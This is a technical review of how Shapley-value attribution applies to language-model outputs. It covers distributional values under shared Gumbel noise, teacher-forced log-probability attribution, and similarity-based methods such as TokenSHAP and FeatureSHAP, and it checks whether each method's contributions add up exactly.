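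### Contributions as changes of answer

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, instead examine how the answer drawn from a model's distribution changes when an input joins a coalition. The input's contribution is therefore random, and might be "cloud to sun" in some draws and "no change" in others.

Dividing a distribution among the inputs makes sense only if the coalitions share their randomness. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.5, whether or not it sees a certain input. If we draw the two answers independently, they will differ half of the time, and the input will seem to matter. Franceschi and colleagues draw the random noise once and reuse it for every coalition, so an input that doesn't affect the probabilities never changes the answer.

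When the answer is either yes or no, the noise can be a random number u between 0 and 1, and the model answers yes if u is at most its probability of yes. An input that raises this probability from 0.10 to 0.30 changes the answer from no to yes whenever u falls between those two values, which happens in 20% of draws.

With three or more options, the method uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each option's logit and picks the option with the highest total. This selects each option with exactly the probability the model gives it. If the noise stays fixed while the logits change, the answer can only switch to an option whose logit rose relative to the old answer's.

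In the weather example, adding A first raises the logit of sun relative to those of cloud and rain, so every switch must end at sun. The probability of cloud falls from 0.30 to 0.12 and the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.08, so 18% of draws switch from cloud to sun and 12% from rain to sun. Adding A second switches no draws. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives 9% for cloud to sun and 6% for rain to sun. B's contribution is calculated the same way.

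| Change of answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud to sun | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Rain to sun | 6.0% | 0% |
| Sun to cloud | 0% | 2.7% |
| Sun to rain | 0% | 13.2% |
| Cloud to rain | 0% | 4.3% |
| No change | 85.0% | 76.1% |

B switches some answers from cloud to sun and others from sun to cloud. Its Shapley composition does not show this, because B doubles the ratio of sun to cloud when it is added first and halves it when it is added second. The two effects cancel, so B appears neutral between sun and cloud.

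### What adds up exactly

Franceschi and colleagues prove an efficiency property that applies to each draw of the noise separately, not to the percentages in the table. Once the noise is fixed, every coalition has one answer, which we can write as a vector such as (1, 0, 0) for sun. If we average each input's changes over coalitions and then add these averages across inputs, we get exactly the final answer's vector minus the starting answer's vector.

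If we also average over the noise, we get the ordinary Shapley values of the probabilities. For A, these work out from the table as +0.15 for sun, −0.09 for cloud and −0.06 for rain.

The inputs' chances of switching the answer do not add up to the chance that the answer with both inputs differs from the answer with neither. A changes the answer in 15.0% of cases and B in 23.9%, a total of 38.9%, but the answers with both and with neither differ in only 18.8% of draws. The sum is larger because an answer can change when one input is added and change back when the next one is.

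In the XOR game, a model answers yes (1) if it receives exactly one of two inputs, and no (0) otherwise. Whichever input is added first changes the answer from no to yes, and the other changes it back. Each input's ordinary Shapley value is the average of these two changes, (1 − 1)/2 = 0. These values satisfy local accuracy, since the output is 0 with no inputs and 0 with both, but they make it look as if neither input matters. Each input's distributional value is +1 or −1, each with probability ½, which shows that the input always changes the answer.

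Shapley compositions don't solve this problem. They are undefined here because the probabilities are 0 and 1. If we change these to 0.01 and 0.99, the factors cancel and both inputs get the uniform distribution.

Even with distributional values, we have to average over coalitions before adding. If we draw a coalition separately for each input in the XOR game, both inputs may contribute +1, giving a total of 2 when it should be 0. Drawing one order for all the inputs avoids this, because a −1 then always follows the +1.

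Cancellation also affects less extreme cases. Franceschi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the iris data and ranked the inputs for each flower, first by the chance that an input changes the answer and then by the sum of its absolute Shapley values over the three classes. The rankings differed for around 80% of the flowers, and about a third of these differences involved the most important input. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, but this result doesn't show which is better.

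### The noise is a choice

The individual switches depend on how the noise is built, even when the model's probabilities stay the same. Franceschi and colleagues say that distributional values don't depend on how the noise is built, provided that it reproduces the model's probabilities, but this is true only of the averages. Suppose we sample the weather by placing sun, cloud and rain in that order on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picking a random point. A now switches cloud to sun in 15% of cases and rain to cloud in 6%, a total of 21% instead of 15%, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

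Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two sampling mechanisms can have identical probabilities and still imply different outcomes under a change. They justify Gumbel noise by its simplicity and its earlier use in the study of human choice. One advantage here is that Gumbel noise produces no switches between cloud and rain, whose ratio A leaves unchanged.

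But Gumbel noise doesn't minimize switches. Going from no inputs to the satellite image changes the answer in 18.8% of draws, although noise designed for that pair of distributions could reduce this to the minimum, 14.2%, which is the total variation distance (TV) between them. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, uses the fact that answers under shared Gumbel noise agree with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV).

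When someone can only sample from a model, Franceschi and colleagues suggest reusing the random seed, but the result then depends on how the software turns random numbers into answers.

### A gender probe of GPT-2

Franceschi and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its larger version GPT-2 XL. They compared sentences about a man, such as "He works as a", with the same sentences about a woman, using rephrasings written by ChatGPT. For each sentence, they limited the continuations to a list of around 100 and rescaled their probabilities. The table shows the effect of changing the subject from male to female, averaged over the rephrasings.

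| Sentence | Model | Any change | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He/She works as a … | GPT-2 | 80.1% | Pilot to nurse, 29.5% |
| He/She works as a … | GPT-2 XL | 45.8% | Lawyer to nurse, 7.2% |
| He/She wanted to go to the … with friends | GPT-2 | 28.0% | Game to school, 10.0% |
| He/She wanted to go to the … with friends | GPT-2 XL | 12.6% | Bar to house, 6.1% |

The results are easier to read than a hundred separate contributions, one for each continuation, but they depend on the list of occupations. In GPT-2, the change of gender also switched "pilot" to "volunteer" in 12.2% of cases, so "pilot" must have had at least 42% of the rescaled probability after the male sentences. Adding or removing a few occupations could change these figures considerably.

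The probe also doesn't divide an output among inputs. The sentences are formally players too, but the researchers calculated a contribution only for gender, which they added to one sentence at a time. The experiment demonstrates how to count switches, but it doesn't test the efficiency property.

### From the next token to a whole text

Both methods can handle a next-token distribution, since one call to the model gives every probability. For each input, Shapley compositions need one number per token, while distributional values need one per pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, one can store only the largest of these numbers or use a shortlist of tokens, as in the gender probe.

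Recent work often reduces the distribution to a single number first. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, study models that answer questions about images. They first record the answer distribution p_text that a model gives when it sees only the text. The value of a coalition is then

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and p_S is the answer distribution for coalition S. The contributions add up to how much closer the full input brings the model to its text-only answer.

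This score shows whether the model relies on what it would have said without the image, but like any single score it misses some changes. For example, it stays the same when an image patch only swaps the probabilities of two answers that are equally likely from the text alone.

Their final bias score doesn't preserve the sum either, because it averages the contributions of text and image separately and passes the image average through a curved function. Across nine models, the score still had a rank correlation of −0.57 with correct answers, so answers with a higher bias score were more often wrong.

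The paper also outlines an extension to longer answers. It fixes the answer the model gives to the full input and treats each position in that answer as a separate game over the whole vocabulary. A single pass through the model per coalition gives the distributions at all positions. However, each is a distribution for the next token after a fixed beginning, so together they don't form the distribution over all possible answers.

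The entropy of that larger distribution, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, can be divided among the inputs without listing every text. The entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its parts, each given the parts before it. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) proves that an input's contribution to the total is likewise the sum of its contributions to these terms. Across inputs, the contributions add up to the difference between the entropy for the case being explained and the average entropy over all cases. The researchers tested this on forecasting models, but the mathematics also covers tokens.

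Koenen and colleagues argue that explaining each part separately can miss an input's effect on how the parts depend on each other. Suppose an input makes two coin tosses always match. Each toss is still 50:50, so the input contributes nothing to either, but the joint entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Explaining the tosses one by one is what misses this effect, although Koenen and colleagues present the failure as a consequence of the rigidity theorem. The probabilities of the four joint outcomes do change, so separate Shapley values for those probabilities reveal the effect. Texts have far too many joint outcomes to list. Entropy avoids that problem, but it can't distinguish a model that is 90% sure of one answer from a model that is 90% sure of the opposite.

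Another way to avoid the list is to generate a text, change the model or the prompt, and generate again with the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with modified versions of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and found that supposedly narrow modifications also changed unrelated completions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the prompt instead. It reconstructs noise that would have produced a given piece of student writing, puts a new target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a similar text of different quality. Both studies look at the effect of one change at a time and don't divide an effect among several inputs.

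Doing so for long texts would be harder still, because small differences accumulate. *Same Luck, Different Choice* gives a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᴸ on the chance that two texts of L tokens are identical, where ε is the largest total variation distance at any step. If an input shifts every next-token distribution by 1%, texts of 100 tokens stay identical in at least 13% of draws. With any noise drawn independently for each token, as Gumbel noise is, this share cannot exceed 37%. For a 5% shift, the upper limit is 0.6%. The chance of "any change" would then be close to 100% for every such input, whether it altered the meaning or only the wording. There are also so many possible texts that most of the recorded switches would occur only once, so one would have to group the texts by meaning to get informative percentages.

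Shapley compositions are difficult to apply to text because centring requires an average over the log-probabilities of all possible texts. Comparing two particular texts doesn't require this average. It needs only the log-ratio of their probabilities, which a language model can calculate token by token. The inputs' contributions to this log-ratio add up exactly as long as neither probability is zero.

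## What adds up when the probability of a fixed text is explained?

The log-probability of a single text can be divided among the inputs in the same way as the log-ratio of two texts. One chooses a text y, usually the answer that the model gave to the full prompt, and assigns each coalition the value

v(S) = log p(y | S)

where p(y | S) is the probability that the model would write exactly y after seeing only the inputs in S. The model writes no new text for the coalitions, so random sampling can't affect the result. Every coalition has one definite value, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between log p(y | N) and log p(y | ∅).

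### Feeding the answer back to the model

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token:

log p(y | S) = log p(y₁ | S) + log p(y₂ | S, y₁) + log p(y₃ | S, y₁, y₂) + …

The terms come from appending y to the visible part of the prompt and reading off the probability that the model assigns to each token of y. This is called teacher forcing, because the model continues from a given text instead of from its own output. One pass through the model per coalition covers all the tokens.

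Suppose we ask a model who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and supply two passages. Passage A lists laureates with their years, and passage B gives 1901 as the year the prizes began. The question always stays in the prompt. The answer is "Wilhelm Röntgen", which we treat as two tokens.

| Log-probability | Wilhelm | Röntgen | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passage (base value) | −6.00 | −3.00 | −9.00 |
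| A alone | −3.00 | −2.00 | −5.00 |
| B alone | −5.00 | −2.00 | −7.00 |
| Both passages | −1.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Contribution of A | +3.25 | +1.25 | +4.50 |
| Contribution of B | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.50 |

For the whole answer, A adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 4.5. B adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its contribution is 2.5. The two contributions sum to 7, which is the rise in log-probability from −9 to −2.

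The last two rows form an input-by-output table. Each column adds up to the change in one token's log-probability, by local accuracy. Each row adds up to one passage's contribution to the whole answer, by additivity, because the answer's value function is the sum of its tokens' value functions.

On the probability scale, the contributions become multipliers. The two passages raise the probability of the answer from 0.012% to 13.5%, a factor of about 1,097. A contributes a factor of e^4.5, or about 90, and B contributes e^2.5, or about 12. A's factor of 90 is a geometric mean over the two orders, because A multiplies the probability by 55 when it comes first and by 148 when it comes second. The single entries also become multipliers. A makes "Wilhelm" about 26 times as probable, and makes "Röntgen" about 3.5 times as probable once "Wilhelm" is in place.

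With teacher forcing, the model receives "Wilhelm" as input in every coalition, even when neither passage is visible, so the second column measures only what the passages add after the answer has begun. If the first name makes the surname almost certain, the passages get little credit for the surname, even if it is the word the reader cares about. The row totals don't have this problem, because they cover the whole answer.

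### Log-odds in the SHAP library

The software library SHAP, which implements Lundberg and Lee's method, produces such tables for text. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* examines how the prompt "I know many people who are Russian." affects the probability of the continuation "They love their vodka!" The table groups all the prompt tokens except "Russian" into one row.

| | They | love | their | vodka | ! | Total |
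|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −8.25 | −5.97 | −3.67 | −9.30 | −4.05 | −31.23 |
| "Russian" | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.02 | +2.65 | +0.18 | +2.23 |
| Other tokens | −0.05 | +1.28 | +0.80 | −0.26 | −1.06 | +0.72 |
| Full prompt | −8.78 | −4.77 | −2.89 | −6.92 | −4.92 | −28.29 |

Every column adds up, apart from rounding. "Russian" contributes almost nothing except at "vodka", where it multiplies the odds by about 14. When other nationalities replace "Russian", "Italian" contributes +0.78 to "vodka", "German" +0.73, "American" −0.52 and "Indian" −0.67, all from the same base value. The table therefore shows a stereotype in the model that a single total for the sentence would partly hide.

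According to SHAP's documentation, the scores are log-odds, not log-probabilities. Each column then adds up to its token's log-odds, but the grand total is neither the log-probability nor the log-odds of the sentence. Log-odds and log-probabilities differ little here because the tokens are all improbable, but they differ a lot for probable tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its log-probability increases by only 0.10, but its log-odds increase by 2.40, as much as they do for a rise from 0.01 to 0.10. In a long, fluent text, where the model is nearly certain of many tokens, the row totals in log-odds could mostly reflect small changes in the probabilities of those tokens.

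When a model returns only text, SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* approximates the log-odds with a second model. The original model generates an answer for each coalition, and the second model estimates how probable the target text is given that answer. The contributions then add up to a score from the second model.

### An average over tokens

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, a framework for explaining summaries and answers based on long documents. It first scores whole sentences and then splits the important ones into phrases or words. Its main output score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

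v(S) = (1/T) × log p(y | S)

where T is the number of tokens. In the Nobel example, the average rises from −4.5 to −1, and the Shapley contributions are 2.25 for A and 1.25 for B. Dividing by T makes answers of different lengths easier to compare and leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. But A's contribution now corresponds to a factor of about 9.5 per token, and one has to multiply by T before converting it into a factor for the whole answer.

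MExGen doesn't guarantee even this sum, because it replaces full Shapley values with three calculations that need less compute. L-SHAP hides only text near the unit it is scoring. C-LIME fits a linear model to the scores of lightly edited prompts. Leave-one-out hides one unit at a time. In the example, it would give A 2.5 and B 1.5, a total of 4 instead of 3.5.

The researchers tested the explanations by removing the text with the highest contributions and measuring how far the output score fell. For a small summarization model, DistilBart, on a set of news articles, the area under the resulting curve was 14.7 for both C-LIME and L-SHAP, against 10.7 for SHAP's default method for text. On the other four combinations of model and dataset, C-LIME beat SHAP's default method by 1.0 to 3.8 points. The researchers write that C-LIME beat all other methods in every case, but their results show L-SHAP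 ahead of it in one, 14.7 to 13.5. Since removal tests depend only on how an explanation ranks the text, they don't show whether the contributions add up to the right total.

The paper also compares output scores. Besides the average log-probability, it tries five scores for models that return only text:

- the similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one;
- BERTScore, which compares the two answers token by token using embeddings;
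- BARTScore, the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the original answer when it reads the new one;
- a variant of BARTScore taken from SHAP's summarization example;
- the log-odds, according to another model, that one answer implies the other.

The log-probability score ranked the input text noticeably differently from the other scores. Explanations based on it also did well on all three scores the researchers used to judge them, while the other explanations usually did best when judged by the score they were based on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore recommend log-probabilities wherever they are available, and found BERTScore to be the closest substitute.

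In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, more participants thought that the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model wrote its summary, and more preferred them. The researchers infer that in some cases, having access only to the model's text may not make the explanations worse. But the participants couldn't see inside the model, so their answers are better evidence of which explanations look plausible than of which are accurate, as the paper acknowledges. The published version, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues in 2025, adds a comparison with explanations that language models write about their own answers, and reports that MExGen's are more faithful.

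### Coalitions that follow grammar

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains a single token, the most probable next word after a sentence. Its value function is the probability of that word, not its logarithm. The method arranges the sentence as a grammatical tree, usually with the main verb at the top, and uses only coalitions that fill the tree from the top down, so a word never joins a coalition that contains words from lower levels.

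This restriction breaks local accuracy. Take a two-word sentence with A at the top of the tree and B below it. The probabilities are those from the first example in this report: 0.10 with neither word, 0.30 with A, 0.20 with B and 0.60 with both. SyntaxShap lets A join only the empty coalition, so A gets 0.20. It lets B join either the empty coalition, where B adds 0.10, or A, where B adds 0.30, so B gets the average, 0.20. The two contributions total 0.40, but the probability rose by 0.50. A weighted version divides each contribution by the word's level in the tree, which halves B's and reduces the total to 0.30.

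In the example, the values don't add up because the marginal contributions no longer form complete orders. Half of B's contribution comes from an order in which B is added first, but A's contribution from being added second in that order isn't counted, so the intermediate values don't cancel. If B were added only after A, it would get 0.30 and the sum would be exact. Amara and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the nonlinearity of language models, which means that adding a word can lower the output. That can't be the reason, since Shapley values add up for any value function, and every added word in the example raises the probability.

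The explanations were still useful. The researchers kept the half of each sentence's words with the highest contributions and measured how much probability the ten most likely next words lost, so a smaller loss is better. For the model Mistral 7B on a set of general statements, the loss was 0.615 with SyntaxShap and 0.687 with both SHAP's default text method and randomly picked words. For GPT-2, the loss was 0.512 with SyntaxShap and 0.518 with ordinary Shapley values.

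A second test used 15 sentences in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". An explanation should give little weight to a word that the model ignores. SyntaxShap ranked the negation third or lower in 80% of the sentences, compared with 60% for ordinary Shapley values. The sample is small. Also, a negation can change the probabilities without changing the most likely word, so a high rank isn't necessarily a mistake.

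### When nobody knows the possible answers

Fixing y in advance is awkward for open questions, because different coalitions may produce unexpected answers. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) explains every answer the coalitions produce. It can't use log-probabilities, because ordinary text generation finds only one or a few likely answers per coalition. Every other answer counts as having probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

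They borrow a solution from the study of voting, where the Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each passage or word is a voter, and each possible answer is a candidate. For a given answer, an input's contribution is

φᵢ = the Shapley average of max(0, p(S ∪ {i}) − p(S))

where p(S) is the probability of that answer when the model sees S. If the model always writes its likeliest answer, p is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the share of orders in which adding the input switches the model to that answer.

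Suppose the model in the Nobel example answers "Albert Einstein" with neither passage or with B alone, "Marie Curie" with A alone, and "Wilhelm Röntgen" with both. If A comes first, it switches the answer to Curie, and B then switches it to Röntgen. If B comes first, nothing changes until A switches the answer to Röntgen. So for Röntgen, A and B each get ½, and the total of 1 matches the change in probability from 0 to 1. For Curie, A gets ½ and B gets nothing, so the total is ½, although the probability of Curie is 0 both without the passages and with both of them. Ordinary Shapley values would give B −½ for switching away from Curie, which would make the total zero.

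In general, the contributions to an answer add up to the average number of times the model switches to it as it receives the inputs. In many voting games this equals the final outcome, because a winning coalition that gains a member still wins. With a model's answers the two can differ, because one passage can introduce an answer and the next can remove it. The distributional values of Franceschi and colleagues avoid this problem by recording both the old and the new answer.

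The published pseudocode also departs from the formula by comparing the first answer in each order with an empty text instead of the answer the model gives without any passages. In the example, B would get credit for "Albert Einstein" whenever it came first, even though the model already gave that answer.

The scores are still useful for ranking passages despite both problems. Enouen and colleagues used them to reorder search results so that relevant passages came first. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5. On another dataset, MIRACL, the area fell from 80.2 to 77.3, which they attribute to missing labels. With model-generated labels added, reordering raised it from 84.5 to 86.4. A rival method based on the model's attention weights reached 88.4 on Natural Questions, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on Shapley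 values.

### The distribution at each position

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' extension to longer answers also uses teacher forcing, but it applies their KL score at each position instead of scoring the tokens of the fixed answer. Each column of the table therefore adds up to how much closer the full input brings the model to its text-only prediction at that position. The columns don't add up to the log-probability of the answer, and an input can get a large contribution at a position without making the chosen token more probable.

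The researchers suggest averaging text and image contributions at each position to see whether a model starts by describing the image and later drifts towards what it would have written without the image. They estimate that the extra tokens would add at most a few percent to the computation in each pass, because images take up far more tokens than answers. They haven't tested any of this on longer answers.

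They did test a version that explains the log-probability of the correct option in a two-way question. It divides

v(S) = log p_∅(c) − log p_S(c)

where c is the correct option, so a positive contribution means that an input draws the model away from the truth. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the resulting bias score ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 99.0% of the time on one benchmark and 95.7% on another. This is less impressive than it sounds. With two options, the model is right exactly when it gives the correct one more than half the probability, and the contributions add up to a quantity calculated from that same probability. The score also requires knowing the correct answer.

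### Why this text and not another?

A contribution to log p(y) explains how probable a text was, which can differ from why the model wrote it. In the vodka example, the model gives the whole sentence a probability of roughly one in two trillion, even with "Russian" in the prompt. Someone chose that sentence, and the table explains its probability as exactly as it would for a sentence the model had written.

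An input can also raise the probability of many answers at once. Suppose the log-probability of "Marie Curie" in the Nobel example is −8 with neither passage, −4 with A, −9 with B and −3 with both. A's contribution to "Marie Curie" is then 5 and B's is 0. A makes "Marie Curie" 148 times as probable and "Wilhelm Röntgen" 90 times as probable, so its large contribution to "Wilhelm Röntgen" doesn't mean that it supports that answer over "Marie Curie".

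The remedy is to explain the log-ratio of the two answers. A contributes 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 and B contributes 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, which takes the log-ratio from −1 to +1. The list of laureates slightly favours Curie, while the sentence about 1901 favours Röntgen strongly enough to make him the more likely answer. The sum is still exact, but the explanation now depends on the chosen alternative. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Enouen and colleagues point out that one could collect the answers that arise for different coalitions and track their log-probabilities, which would supply realistic alternatives without naming them in advance.

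A related problem is that y fixes the wording as well as the content. An input that shifts probability from "Wilhelm Röntgen" to "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" may get a negative contribution when y is "Wilhelm Röntgen", even though both names refer to the same person. For short answers, one can add up the probabilities of the acceptable wordings and explain the logarithm of the total, which preserves local accuracy. A paragraph has too many paraphrases for that, which is one reason methods such as TokenSHAP compare generated texts by similarity instead.

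### Models that withhold probabilities

Teacher forcing requires the probability of every token in y, including tokens the model is unlikely to choose for a given coalition. Many commercial interfaces don't provide all of these probabilities. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, and that GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. If a token of y drops out of that list when an input is missing, v(S) is unknown.

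One can still score 1 if the most likely token is the one in y and 0 if it isn't. These scores also add up exactly, but they don't reflect any change that leaves the most likely token the same. Alternatively, one can run an openly available model on the same prompt and answer. This gives exact sums for the substitute's log-probabilities, but the substitute may rely on different parts of the prompt than the original model does.

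### Models that reason first

Many models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, which makes the answer's probability harder to interpret because the trace often settles the answer before the model begins to write it. *explain llm logprobs*, a page in the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, notes that a model asked to estimate a price assigns a much higher probability to its final figure if it reasons first.

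One solution is to keep the trace fixed and treat it as part of the context. But if the trace ends with "so the answer must be Wilhelm Röntgen", the model will give that answer a high probability with or without the passages. The passages' contributions will add up exactly but will be close to zero, even though the model took the name from passage A when it wrote the trace.

Explaining the trace and the answer together avoids this. Their joint log-probability is the log-probability of the trace plus that of the answer given the trace, so the input-by-output table gets more columns. But a trace may have thousands of tokens and the answer only two, in which case most of the total will reflect how the model happened to phrase its reasoning.

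The probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning traces that the model might write for a coalition. One has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If half of the traces give the answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69, whereas the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Both quantities would give exact sums, but only the first is the log-probability of the answer. Nobody can list every trace, so one has to estimate the average from a sample, and the value of a coalition then varies from one sample to the next.

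## What adds up when generated texts are compared by similarity?

When a model returns only text, one can still calculate Shapley values by collecting an answer for each coalition and scoring how similar it is to the answer for the full prompt. If r(S) is the answer that the model writes when it sees only the inputs in S, the value function is

v(S) = similarity between r(S) and r(N)

This needs no log-probabilities, and nobody has to choose a target text or list the possible answers in advance. Most similarity scores give identical texts a 1. As long as the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, v(N) is therefore 1, and local accuracy becomes

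φ₁ + … + φₙ = 1 − v(∅)

The contributions divide a rise in similarity, from v(∅) to 1. They don't divide the text or its meaning.

Suppose the model in the Nobel example again names Einstein with neither passage or with B alone, Curie with A alone, and Röntgen with both, but now answers in sentences such as "Albert Einstein won the prize". Each wrong answer shares three of its five words with the full answer, so it scores 0.6 on simple word overlap. Whichever passage is added second raises the score by 0.4, so averaging over both orders gives each passage a contribution of 0.2, and the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model had answered with names alone, v(∅) would be 0 and each passage would contribute 0.5. The passages affect which name the model gives in the same way in both cases, but the contributions are smaller with full sentences because every answer includes "won the prize".

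A positive contribution means that an input, on average, brings the answer closer to the model's final answer. Passage A on its own changes the answer from Einstein to Curie, but both are equally far from the final answer, so the similarity score stays the same.

### How TokenSHAP calculates its scores

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use this approach to score the tokens of a prompt. They convert each answer into a list of numbers, one per word, using a weighting called TF-IDF. A word's number grows with how often it appears in the answer and shrinks with how many of the texts contain it. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

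cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

With plain word counts, this formula gives the 0.6 in the Nobel example. TF-IDF would give a lower value, because it gives less weight to words that appear in every answer, here "won", "the" and "prize".

The method then takes four steps:

1. Remove each token in turn and collect the model's answer to what remains of the prompt.
2. Do the same for a random sample of other coalitions. A sampling ratio sets how many.
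3. For each token, take the average similarity of the coalitions that include it and subtract the average similarity of those that don't.
4. Normalise the results.

The third step differs from Shapley's formula. If the sample contains every coalition, a plain difference of averages gives the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power. It weights all coalitions equally, while the Shapley value gives equal total weight to each size of coalition. The two values are equal for two inputs but can differ for three or more.

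Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 in a game with three inputs whose value is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Input A belongs to four coalitions, only one of which has value 1, so the average value with A is 1/4. The average without A is 0. A's Banzhaf value is the difference, 1/4, and the other two inputs get the same. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1. With ten inputs that must all be present, the Banzhaf values add up to only about 0.02. They can also add up to more than 1, as they do when any two of three inputs are enough.

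| Game with three inputs | Shapley values | Difference of averages, all coalitions | Difference of averages, one input removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if all three are present | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (total 1) | ¼, ¼, ¼ (total ¾) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Pays 1 if at least two are present | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (total 1) | ½, ½, ½ (total 1½) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Pays 1 if A is present | 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 1, −½, −½ (total 0) |

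The last column shows what happens if the sample contains only the coalitions from the first step. If uᵢ is the similarity that remains after removing token i, that token's score is the average u of the other tokens minus uᵢ. In the sum of all n tokens' scores, each uᵢ appears n − 1 times with weight 1/(n − 1) and once with weight −1, so it cancels. The scores therefore add up to zero for every prompt and model, whatever the value of 1 − v(∅).

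As printed, TokenSHAP's algorithm uses only the n coalitions from its first step. It sets the number of coalitions to the smaller of n and the sampling ratio times the number of possible coalitions, so the first step already fills the quota. This is probably a misprint for the larger of the two, because the experiments use ratios up to 1. In the preprint, Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that the estimates start to improve on those from the first step alone at a ratio of about 0.4. For a 20-token prompt, that ratio would require about 420,000 answers, so anyone who explains a prompt of ordinary length will use a ratio close to zero.

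The sum fails in Horovicz and Goldshmidt's method because of the estimator, not interactions between tokens. They do list an "assumption of additivity" among the method's limitations, and warn that it may fail when tokens interact.

The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words directly, and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's 0.033 may be an artefact of the test.

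### What rescaling hides

The TokenSHAP paper doesn't specify how it normalises scores. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) adapt the method to language models that classify rows of a table. They normalise by subtracting the lowest score from all the scores and then dividing by the new total. The results add up to 1, but that is not local accuracy, because any list of scores adds up to 1 after this treatment unless they are all equal.

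| Scores of A, B and C | Total | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.00 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.30, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.30 | 67%, 33%, 0% |

In the first row, B and C account for 60% of the change, but the rescaled scores show them as having no effect. The second row has the same rescaled scores, although the inputs barely affect the answer. In the third, C pulls the answer away from its final form, but the rescaled scores show C as irrelevant.

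Dividing the scores by their total without subtracting anything first would preserve their proportions, but it would still hide how much the answer changed and whether the original scores summed to the correct total. It also fails when the scores sum to zero, which always happens if tokens are removed only one at a time. Chaudhary and colleagues never query the model with an empty row, so the total the scores should match, 1 − v(∅), is unknown.

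### FeatureSHAP

Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a long prompt. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, present FeatureSHAP, which applies TokenSHAP's method to larger units. It has three exchangeable parts:

- A splitter divides the input into units. For written requirements this is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and for program code it is a parser that separates the statements.
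- A modifier removes the units that a coalition leaves out.
- A comparator scores similarity. For code it is CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and the flow of data, and for text it is BERTScore.

A prompt of 200 tokens might yield only eight units, which reduces the number of coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. But the language model doesn't always split a prompt the same way. Over ten runs per prompt, the most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, and only 20% of the time for the least stable prompt. Contributions from different splits aren't directly comparable because the players are different.

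The researchers tested FeatureSHAP on code generation and code summarization with four models. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, and measured its share of the total attribution. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset. The table gives the range of average shares across the eight combinations of task and model, where lower is better.

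| Method | Nonsense sentence | Unit from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 1.0–4.9% | 0.9–3.5% |
| TokenSHAP, added up per unit | 4.1–10.2% | 4.9–12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to assign shares | not tested | 1.4–3.1% |
| Random shares | 16.1–19.4% | 14.6–19.0% |

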